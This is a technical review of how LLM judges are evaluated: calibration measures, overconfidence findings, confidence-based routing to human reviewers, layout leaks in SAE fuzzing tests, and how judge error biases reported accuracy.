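A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups (bins) with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that is right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

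Here N is the number of verdicts and n_b is the number in bin b. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − o)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. Its confidence is 0.95 in the first five, four of which are right, and 0.80 in the other five, three of which are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.20, so its ECE is their average, 0.175. The table compares these confidence scores with two other sets for the same verdicts.

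| Confidence scores | First five (4 right) | Other five (3 right) | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.231 |
| Same for every verdict | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Correct for each group | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 |

The second set has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which verdicts to check. The third set has a better Brier score because that score also depends on how well the confidence scores separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. So a good Brier score doesn't by itself show that the confidence scores match how often the judge is right. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared several models' estimates of whether a passage was relevant to a search. The commercial model Jev had a better Brier score than its competitors on one dataset, mainly because it separated relevant from irrelevant passages better.

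### How overconfident are judges?

An often-quoted 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues is that language models mostly know what they know. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) summarises the finding as models having higher confidence in correct answers but imperfect self-assessment. One of the 2022 methods asks a model whether its own answer is true and measures the probability that it responds "True".

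That method has done poorly on text-rating tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) had models score texts on 14 scales, such as formality and politeness, and counted a score as right if it was close enough to the human rating. It tested the 2022 method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method's ECE was between 0.36 and 0.69, and for three of the four models it was worse than asking the model for a confidence number.

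Judges of other models' answers have also been overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, with an ECE of about 0.22 for both token probabilities and stated confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. These are some of their results:

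| Judge | Share right | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48–51% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42–43% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Based on its token probabilities, GPT-4.1 was about 98% confident on average, but it was right only 63% of the time. Repeated runs didn't help, because the model usually gave the same answer each time, even when it was wrong.

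These figures probably exaggerate the problem for judges of descriptions. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, whereas deciding whether a review "mentions lack of legroom" is usually easy. Some of the accuracies are also suspiciously low. Guessing between two answers should be right half the time, but the weakest judge, Mistral Nemo, was right about 20% of the time. Counting unreadable answers as wrong could explain this, but the paper doesn't report whether that happened. Whatever the cause, it would also have raised the ECE.

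Ibrahim and Zaki's tests are closer to judging descriptions, because the models sorted texts by properties such as emotion, politeness and stance. They compared the language models' stated confidence with the probabilities from Jev, which is designed to choose among given options instead of writing text. Jev's median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.157. Three Claude models did better, the best with a median of 0.066, and the other 16 language models did worse. So some recent models can state their confidence fairly accurately, at least on typical tasks.

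Other judges' confidence hardly varies. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested a model's judgments of whether a passage is relevant to a search. Token probabilities showed that the model was almost always "absolutely confident", whether or not the passage was relevant.

### Reasoning and preference training

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 had further training in step-by-step reasoning. R1's ECE for stated confidence was about a third of V3's. Their average stated confidence, inferred from the published figures, was nearly the same (about 89% for R1 and 86% for V3), so R1 was better calibrated mainly because it was right more often.

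Reasoning can also make a model's confidence more realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on a test called LifeEval, which doesn't involve judging texts. The two groups scored about the same, but the reasoning models had an average confidence of 54% and an ECE of 0.04, compared with 67% and 0.15 for the chat models. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models trained by reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach reasoning, were poor at stating their confidence. Their token probabilities were usually more accurate than the confidence they stated.

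The effect of preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly, is less clear. None of these studies tested the same judge before and after it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that when answers are marked only as right or wrong, a model that guesses will on average score higher than one that admits uncertainty. This argument could apply to any training or testing that marks answers this way.

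### Which results does miscalibration affect?

A judge can rank texts correctly even if its scores are too high or too low. In the study of social-science scales, GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of any model tested (0.61), but its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.47.

Suppose a judge scores four reviews from each of two collections, and we replace every score with its square root. This keeps the reviews in the same order but raises low scores proportionally more than high ones.

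| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts | Yes, yes, no, no | No, no, yes, no |
| Original scores | 0.81, 0.64, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 |
| Square roots | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |

The next table shows the effect on four common measures. The last column shows the effect of halving the original scores, which is a linear change.

| Measure | Original | Square roots | Halved |
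|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Pearson correlation with people's verdicts | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Correct verdicts, counting scores above 0.5 as yes | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| V′ (average for A minus average for B) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order doesn't affect it. Pearson correlation, which simulation uses to compare predicted and true activity, doesn't change if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Chen proves this and notes that other order-preserving changes generally alter the correlation. The effect is small here but can be larger.

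Distorting the scores can change accuracy at a fixed threshold, even when the distortion is linear. Halving the scores turns every verdict into a no, and taking their square roots turns two correct rejections into false acceptances. Detection and fuzzing normally use only yes-or-no verdicts, so distorted probabilities affect them only when a score crosses the threshold. Paulo and colleagues suggest using token probabilities to improve these tests. If those probabilities are used, AUROC would be a safer measure than their average.

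V′ is more vulnerable to distorted scores. In this example, people's verdicts give a V of 0.25, while the original scores give a V′ of 0.10 and their square roots give 0. Adding the same amount to every score would not change V′, because the amount cancels out in the subtraction. Halving every score would halve V′ for every description, so their order would stay the same. But a distortion like the square root can change which description ranks first.

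If the scores are calibrated separately in each collection, V′ will equal V apart from sampling error. Calibration over the two collections combined is not enough, because overly high scores in one can offset overly low scores in the other and still distort the difference.

### When 0.5 is the right answer

A score near 0.5 can mean that people would disagree about the text or that the judge lacks knowledge. If half of readers would say that the passenger who sat sideways to Vancouver "mentions lack of legroom", 0.5 is the correct score, and a judge could in principle be certain that it is. But a judge might also give 0.5 to a report about an obscure psychedelic because it doesn't recognise the drug's name, even though every expert would give the same answer. The description may need clarifying in the first case, and the judge needs more knowledge in the second.

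D5's judge was trained on averages of several people's ratings, so its scores predict the average rating people would give. They don't estimate the chance that the judge is wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat them as confidence in its verdict.

Whether a judge's confidence scores look accurate depends on how researchers define the right answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of a text on which 60% of people choose one label. A model that predicts this label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated against the majority vote, but its score doesn't show that 40% of people disagree. A judge that gives the label a score of 0.6 has a worse Brier score than the confident model when measured against the majority label (0.16 versus 0), but a better one on average when measured against the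 answer of one randomly chosen person (0.24 versus 0.40).

Ni and colleagues also asked models to predict what share of annotators would apply a label, such as hate speech or a positive emotion. On the texts annotators disagreed about most, models trained to reason did better than preference-trained models from the same base in only 18% of comparisons. A closer look at 40 texts suggested that this was because the reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the preference-trained models took more account of people's different backgrounds.

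Neither kind of large model predicted the split among annotators well. In this set, between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, so a program that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The models were off by 19 to 29 points on average. Two small models trained directly on people's answers were also off by more than 17 points on one of the five datasets, but they did better than the best large model on most of the others.

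Models predicted disagreement among annotators better when they estimated what share would choose each label than when researchers counted the models' own answers over ten runs. In the repeated runs, the models had to give the most likely label, and a model can give the same label every time even if it would predict that annotators disagree.

### Can low confidence find the mistakes?

According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the most common way to combine people and models is to have a model label everything and send its least confident labels to people. This only needs wrong labels to have lower confidence than correct ones, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. Researchers can measure how well confidence separates wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC, where 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding mistakes.

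For GPT-4 Turbo, Jung and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.73 from token probabilities on two datasets, but 0.55 on each from stated confidence. A review queue sorted by its stated confidence would have been little better than one in random order.

Asking the question five times, each time with worked examples labelled by a different person, and averaging the probabilities cut the ECE from about 0.2 to 0.10 on one dataset and 0.04 on the other. It also raised the AUROC to 0.72 and 0.76. The method is meant to imitate different people's opinions, but examples with random labels produced about three-quarters or more of the improvement in ECE, so most of that improvement may come from averaging over several prompts.

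GPT-4.1's stated confidence was more useful in the tests by Tian and colleagues. On the 38% of pairs where its confidence was within ten points of either end of the scale, nearly always the top, it was right 83% of the time. On the rest, the published figures imply that it was right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Sending the rest to people would have caught about 83% of its mistakes, but people would have had to judge 62% of the pairs.

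Ibrahim and Zaki found that sending Jev's less confident verdicts to a stronger language model was at least as accurate as using the stronger model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost. But the confidence scores were much less useful on some tasks than on others. On the median task, Jev was right on 82% of the texts for which its confidence was 0.9 or higher. On a task about empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it was right on only 38% of such texts, about what one would expect from guessing.

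The language models also did badly on the empathy task, while an older, smaller model trained on the task's own labels did far better. So the annotators may have followed a rule that the instructions didn't make clear. If so, a judge working from those instructions can't be expected to lower its confidence to account for that rule.

Using examples that people have labelled to choose the confidence threshold is safer than trusting the scores as they are. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on comparisons of summaries. When they accepted GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts with a confidence score of at least 0.9, they met this target in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they instead used 500 labelled examples to set thresholds for a chain of three models, with a margin for sampling error, they met the target in 91% of the splits but left 44% of the comparisons without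 a verdict.

Researchers shouldn't simply discard those uncertain cases, because the texts that remain may not be typical. In their social-science study, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to estimate how strongly the tone of US central bank minutes was related to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only sentences with a confidence above 90 reduced the model's slope further, to 0.026. This is one example, from 37 documents, but V′ could go wrong in the same way if one collection contains more borderline texts than the other.

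It is better to hide the judge's verdict from people who review the uncertain cases. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which annotators tended to defer to a model's suggested labels and worked no faster.

People should also check a random sample of the confident decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was more like a third, and gave 69 of its decisions the highest confidence score. It agreed with people on about 93% of those, so a review of only its less confident decisions would have missed about five disagreements.

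## Does a high score show that the judge used the description?

A fuzzing test is meant to show whether a judge can match marked tokens to a description. But if the positive and negative items differ in layout, such as in how many tokens are marked, a simple program can tell them apart without reading the description or the text. A judge could then score well by using the description, the layout or both. Chen calls such a program an explanation-free rule, and shows in an October 2026 preprint that very simple ones score higher than language models on a large public collection of fuzzing tests.

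### How the test items give away the answer

Neuronpedia, the public website of feature descriptions, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen examined 1,001 of these tests, which cover 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Nearly all used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens, with the most active token in the middle, in ninth place. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activity, which nearly always includes the ninth. A negative passage has no activity to guide the marks, so the software picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every negative passage. Negative passages also have more marks, 3.6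 on average compared with 1.9 in activating passages, because the software bases the number on all the active tokens in the activating passages, including those too weak to be marked there.

An invented run might look like this:

| Passage | Marked positions |
|---|---|
| Positive | 9 |
| Positive | 9, 10 |
| Positive | 8, 9 |
| Negative | 2, 5, 12, 16 |
| Negative | 2, 5, 12, 16 |

Simple rules can sort these passages using only the marks on the tokens, without the words. One such rule is to answer yes whenever the ninth token is marked, and another is to answer yes unless exactly four tokens are marked. On the 1,001 runs, the first kind of rule had an average balanced accuracy of 0.979 and the second 0.969, while the language models averaged 0.838.

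The clue that gives away the answer differs between sets of tests. Neuronpedia's newer tests for the model Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest activity can be anywhere, so the centre token is little help in guessing the answer, but the number of marks still helps. Chen also built items with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's software for these tests. Delphi marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every negative but in only 4.3% of positives, so the position rule for delphi is to answer yes unless that token is marked.

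| Test items | Position rule | Count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (1,001 runs) | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (27 runs) | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with delphi (50 features) | 0.978 | 0.944 | Not tested |

None of these rules works on detection tests, because the passages in those tests have no marks. Chen found a different fault in delphi that could affect any test. Of each feature's 50 activating test passages, 10 had already been given to the model that wrote the description.

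### How much can the marks alone reveal?

Chen gives an upper limit for any rule that looks only at the marks. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the positives and the negatives. To calculate TV, take each possible outcome, find the difference between its share of the positives and its share of the negatives, add up the differences (ignoring their signs) and halve the total. Suppose the outcome is the number of marked tokens:

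| Marked tokens | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The differences add up to 1.4, so TV is 0.7. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

which is 0.85 here. The best rule reaches it by answering yes to passages with one or two marks. It accepts 80% of the positives and rejects 90% of the negatives, and the average is 0.85. TV is therefore the Youden's index of the best possible rule. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, TV is 0 and no rule based on them can beat guessing. If the patterns never overlap, TV is 1 and a rule can be right every time. The count rule's 0.969 on the GPT-2 runs means that TV there averages at least 0.94.

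The limit doesn't apply to a judge that also reads the text, and it doesn't show how a judge reached its answers. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and drops sharply when the judge gets the wrong description. The first condition is strict enough that a judge that ignored the layout and got 84% of the answers right by reading carefully would fail it on Neuronpedia's items. That seems acceptable for a standard of proof, but failing the condition doesn't mean that the judge took a shortcut.

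### Did the judges follow the layout?

There is little sign that they did, although the evidence is thin. The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would put the negatives' marks in the wrong places. When Chen placed those marks at random instead, the centre rule's score fell to 0.880, and it beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The count rule doesn't have this problem, because the runs store the activity values that determine the number of marks.

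The most direct evidence comes from items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. In the stored runs for another 50 features, Chen found only 16 such items for each of three judges. Eleven were positives with an unmarked centre token, and the judges correctly accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were negatives with a marked centre token, and the judges rejected them all. So each judge went against the centre rule on at least 14 of the 16 items, which a judge that relied heavily on the centre token would not have done. But 16 items are too few to rule out a weaker influence.

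It is harder to rule out that the judges relied on the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the count rule also works better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. But this could also be because some features respond sharply to one word. The count rule works well on these features because few of their tokens get marked, and they are probably easier to describe.

Chen also tested whether the layout changes which features score highest, and fixed the plan and criteria in advance. The judge was the commercial model Jev, and the test was simulation. On Neuronpedia's centred passages, a program that predicts activity only on the centre token gets an average correlation of 0.73 in this test. Chen scored 49 features on those passages and again on ordinary web text without the centring. Jev's scores on the centred passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary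 text and 0.51 with the program's scores. If the layout had determined the ranking, the correlation with the program's scores should have been the higher of the two.

This doesn't show that the ranking was unaffected. Chen had no real data with a known distortion to try the test on. In artificial data, the test began to detect a distortion only when the layout made up about 60% of the mixture that produced the scores, so it could easily miss a moderate one. A second test, on which of several descriptions of a feature was best, was inconclusive because ten passages per feature were too few for a stable answer.

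Jev's average correlation fell from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on ordinary text. Some of the drop may be because the ordinary passages were also longer and half of them were random.

A model trained on such data can learn the layout. Chen trained a small model to predict activity from Neuronpedia's centred passages. It scored 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 when trained without descriptions. On ordinary text, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193. Learning the layout is therefore a bigger concern for researchers who train their own judges on stored test items than for those who use a general language model, which has no obvious way to learn that the ninth token matters.

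### Taking the description away

The simplest control is to give the judge another feature's description and leave everything else unchanged. Whatever it still scores must come from something other than the right description. Chen did this for Jev and for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B:

| Judge and test | Right description | Another feature's description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation on ordinary text | 0.331 | 0.013 |
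| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation on ordinary text | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection on Neuronpedia's passages | 0.803 | 0.504 |

The first three rows are correlations, and the last is balanced accuracy. Every score fell almost to chance, so these judges used the descriptions. Chen didn't report this control for the Gemini and Llama judges in the stored fuzzing runs, where it would have been most useful.

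If the score collapses when the judge is given a wrong description, the judge needs the description, but the layout may still help. Suppose a judge says yes only if the description roughly fits the passage and the centre token is marked. With a wrong description, it would say no to nearly everything and score about 0.5, as would a judge that ignores the layout. So it helps to remove the layout cue as well. The wrong-description control also does little to show that a description is accurate, because one that is much too broad would still easily beat a random one.

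For simulation, Chen did this by cutting 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere. The centre program then scored 0.003, and even the best single position, picked afterwards, scored 0.015. In an earlier attempt, Chen joined several of Neuronpedia's short passages together, but the activity still peaked at the centre of each piece. A program that knew where those centres were scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

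For fuzzing, one could give each negative passage the marks of a randomly chosen positive. TV would then be 0, and a rule based only on the marks would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this fix but hasn't built or tested such items. Many of the negatives would still be easy to reject from the text.

### Finding the right passage but the wrong token

A model can also get a fair simulation score without identifying which token matters. Bills and colleagues' test sets combine passages on which a neuron is most active with random ones, so a model can get a fair correlation just by telling the two kinds of passage apart. Suppose one four-token passage has true activity of 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has none. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38 with the true activity.

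Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part reflects how well the model ranks tokens within passages, and the second reflects how well it ranks whole passages. r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activity that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each passage can score at most η, which is 0.38 in the example.

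On 400 neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues released, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published predictions score 0.160. The released files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and a program that predicts activity only on those five scores 0.227. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it can't have used it. But a score of 0.160 on this data doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 could tell which tokens activate a neuron.

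Separating how well a judge ranks passages from how well it ranks tokens within them helps answer this. GPT-4's correlation within passages, r_w, was 0.143, so it had some ability to find the right tokens. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 overall, but about three-quarters of that lead came from ranking passages. On Chen's ordinary text, by contrast, ranking tokens within passages accounted for 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331.

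### High scores for untrained networks

People can misread a score even when the judge uses an accurate description. Researchers often take high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

The researchers made several versions of each of a set of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model. Others had some or all of their trained parameters replaced with random numbers, or were copies saved before training began. In the control version, the model received fresh random noise for each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. The researchers trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 features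 from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and judge the descriptions.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can find features that respond to single words. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". A description that mentions the right word is accurate, and a judge that uses it should score high, but that score doesn't show that the network learned anything.

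Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. H is 0 if all the activity falls on "trainers" and 2 if it is spread evenly over four words. H rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had many features that responded to a range of words and still scored well, which the average score didn't show. The researchers acknowledge that spread-out activity isn't the same as an abstract concept, but it did separate the trained models from the random ones.

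The noise control also gives some evidence about whether the judge relied on layout. Heap and colleagues used a version of delphi that may have marked negatives in a fixed place, as the current version does. If it did, a judge that relied on that cue should have done well on the control too, because the software built those items in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B did hardly better than guessing on the control, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the cue.

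### Scores that barely notice a wrong description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked whether scores fall when a description is too narrow or too broad. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The next table gives their results for three measures. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the description, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

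| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right description.

The researchers turned this into two tests, both starting from the correct labels for a neuron's concept. The missing-labels test removes about half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds about as many false positive labels as there are true ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. The researchers tried 18 measures on simulated neurons and on real ones from image and language models. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version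 of the tests.

Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). AUROC and balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, failed the extra-labels test. On real neurons, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels only 54% of the time.

The problem appears when a feature is rare. Suppose it is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and one description fits exactly those 10 while another also fits 10 others:

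| Description fits | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 active passages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those 10 and 10 others | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Half of the passages that the second description fits are inactive, but these make up only 0.1% of all inactive passages, so balanced accuracy hardly changes. A better judge would not help, because the labels in these tests came from the datasets and are equivalent to the answers of a judge that makes no mistakes.

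Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by its balanced accuracy because that measure doesn't depend on how common the positives are. But someone checking whether a description is too broad needs a measure that changes noticeably when false positives start to outnumber true ones. It also helps to test with negatives that closely resemble positives.

Correlation also failed when the test set was half highly active examples and half random ones, much like the sets used for simulation. In a separate experiment on neurons whose function was known, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the mixed set. So this way of choosing passages lets a model score well without finding the right token, and it also makes broad descriptions look better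 than they are. Ordinary sampling requires far more passages, because most don't activate a rare feature.

### Testing features without descriptions

A test of whether a feature is understandable could leave out the description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, using a task called intruder detection. The judge sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

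The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time on average. They were right more than 80% of the time for one feature in three, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to score high and low on the same features as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The small model Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores matched theirs much less closely. People mostly did better than the language models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

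On the same 105 features, people's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores. This is somewhat reassuring about fuzzing, since people were presumably looking at the words. But it doesn't settle whether judges used the descriptions, because the features with the most recognisable passages may also have the most revealing marks.

Intruder detection also uses marks, so it may have a layout problem too. The four activating passages have their active tokens marked, while the intruder has random tokens marked. Paulo and Belrose avoided the most obvious giveaway by giving the intruder the average number of marks in the activating passages, rounded down. But the intruder still never has more marks than that average, and its marks will probably be scattered, whereas active tokens are often next to each other. A program that picks the passage with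 the fewest or most scattered marks might beat the 20% expected by chance, but Paulo and Belrose don't report trying one.

The researchers also propose a method that takes less computation because it uses a small model instead of a large language model. The small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether active passages are closer to each other than to inactive ones. The correlation between these scores and people's intruder scores was 0.42 before the researchers trained the small model for the task and 0.78 afterward.

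These methods can replace descriptions for comparing SAEs, because a poor description can no longer make a good feature look bad. They would probably not catch the problem that Heap and colleagues found, since four passages containing "trainers" make any fifth one easy to spot. They also can't test whether a particular description is right, and people still need descriptions to search for features or explain them to others. Nor can these methods replace descriptions in a system like D5, where the description is the result.

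Intruder tests can help explain a low detection score. If people and models can easily spot the intruder but the judge does badly with the description, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and the problem is probably the description or how the judge applied it. If neither people nor models can spot the intruder, there may be no better description.

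## How much does judge error change the reported accuracy?

If a judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all groups of examples, it moves every score closer to chance by a predictable amount. If it makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, it can raise scores, lower them or change their ranking.

### When error rates are the same everywhere

Suppose people read 200 passages and decide that a description fits 95 of the 100 that activate a feature and 5 of the 100 that don't. A judge that always agreed with people would give the description a balanced accuracy of 0.95, which we call its true balanced accuracy. The actual judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 against people's verdicts, whether or not the feature is active.

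| Passages | Fit, according to people | Don't fit | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active | 95 | 5 | 0.95 × 95 + 0.15 × 5 = 91 |
| 100 inactive | 5 | 95 | 0.95 × 5 + 0.15 × 95 = 19 |

The judge accepts 91% of the active passages and rejects 81% of the inactive ones, so the reported balanced accuracy is 0.86 instead of 0.95.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Let r be the share of active passages that the description truly fits, q the share of inactive passages that it truly fits, and J Youden's index (here 0.95 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.8). Then

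share of active passages accepted = (1 − specificity) + J × r

share of inactive passages accepted = (1 − specificity) + J × q

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two shares. The term (1 − specificity) is in both, so it cancels, which leaves

reported balanced accuracy − 0.5 = J × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5)

For the example, 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, and 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86.

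Even a perfect description scores only 0.9 with this judge, so a score of 0.86 is better than it looks. Judge error shrinks the differences between descriptions but doesn't change their order, except by chance. For example, two descriptions with true values of 0.95 and 0.90 score 0.86 and 0.82. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly 1/J², or about 1.6, times as many passages.

The same reasoning applies to D5's comparison of two collections. If the judge's error rates are equal in both,

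V′ = J × V

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the equivalent result for comparing two versions of an AI product. Its example judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so the measured difference is 85% of the true difference. Judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the 15% underestimate.

A judge's estimate for a single collection can be much further off, because nothing cancels the false acceptances. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a description fits a share θ of the texts, this judge accepts 0.3 + 0.6θ of them. It would report 31% for a complaint found in 2% of reviews and 87% for one found in 95%. Its estimate is correct only when the true share is 75%, because false acceptances and false rejections are then equally common.

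When a description fits few examples and the judge has the same error rates on two groups, its errors distort the ratio between the groups much more than the difference. Suppose a complaint occurs in 2% of one airline's reviews and 1% of another's, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 for both. The judge will find the complaint in 6.7% of the first airline's reviews and 5.85% of the second's. The difference shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.85, but the complaint looks only 15% more common at the first airline when it is actually twice as common.

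### When error rates differ

Now suppose that "mentions lack of legroom" truly fits 30% of the reviews in collection A and 20% in collection B. The judge accepts 90% of the fitting reviews in both. But it also accepts 25% of the non-fitting reviews in A, compared with 5% in B:

A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.445

B: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.220

The true difference is 0.10, but the difference measured from the judge's labels is 0.225. If we swap the two false-acceptance rates, the judge accepts 0.305 of A and 0.380 of B, so the complaint appears more common in B.

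A judge can have different error rates on two collections even if it treats them the same way. The lenient judge described earlier accepted 40% of reviews that made a different complaint about the seat and 2% of unrelated ones. If other seat complaints make up 60% of the non-fitting reviews in A and 8% in B, that judge's false-acceptance rates are about 25% and 5%. Collections that differ in how often one complaint appears probably also differ in how often similar complaints appear, so unequal errors are likely in the comparisons that people want to make.

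Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the distortion. Let p be the true share of fitting texts in a group, α the judge's false-acceptance rate there and β the share of fitting texts that it misses. The judge overstates the group's share by

b = α(1 − p) − βp

and it overstates the difference between two groups by the difference between their b's. In the example, b is 0.145 for A and 0.02 for B, so the judge adds 0.125 to the true difference of 0.10. Epidemiologists have long known the problem, which arises when a medical test is more accurate in one group of patients than in another. Crayton cites a paper on it from 1954.

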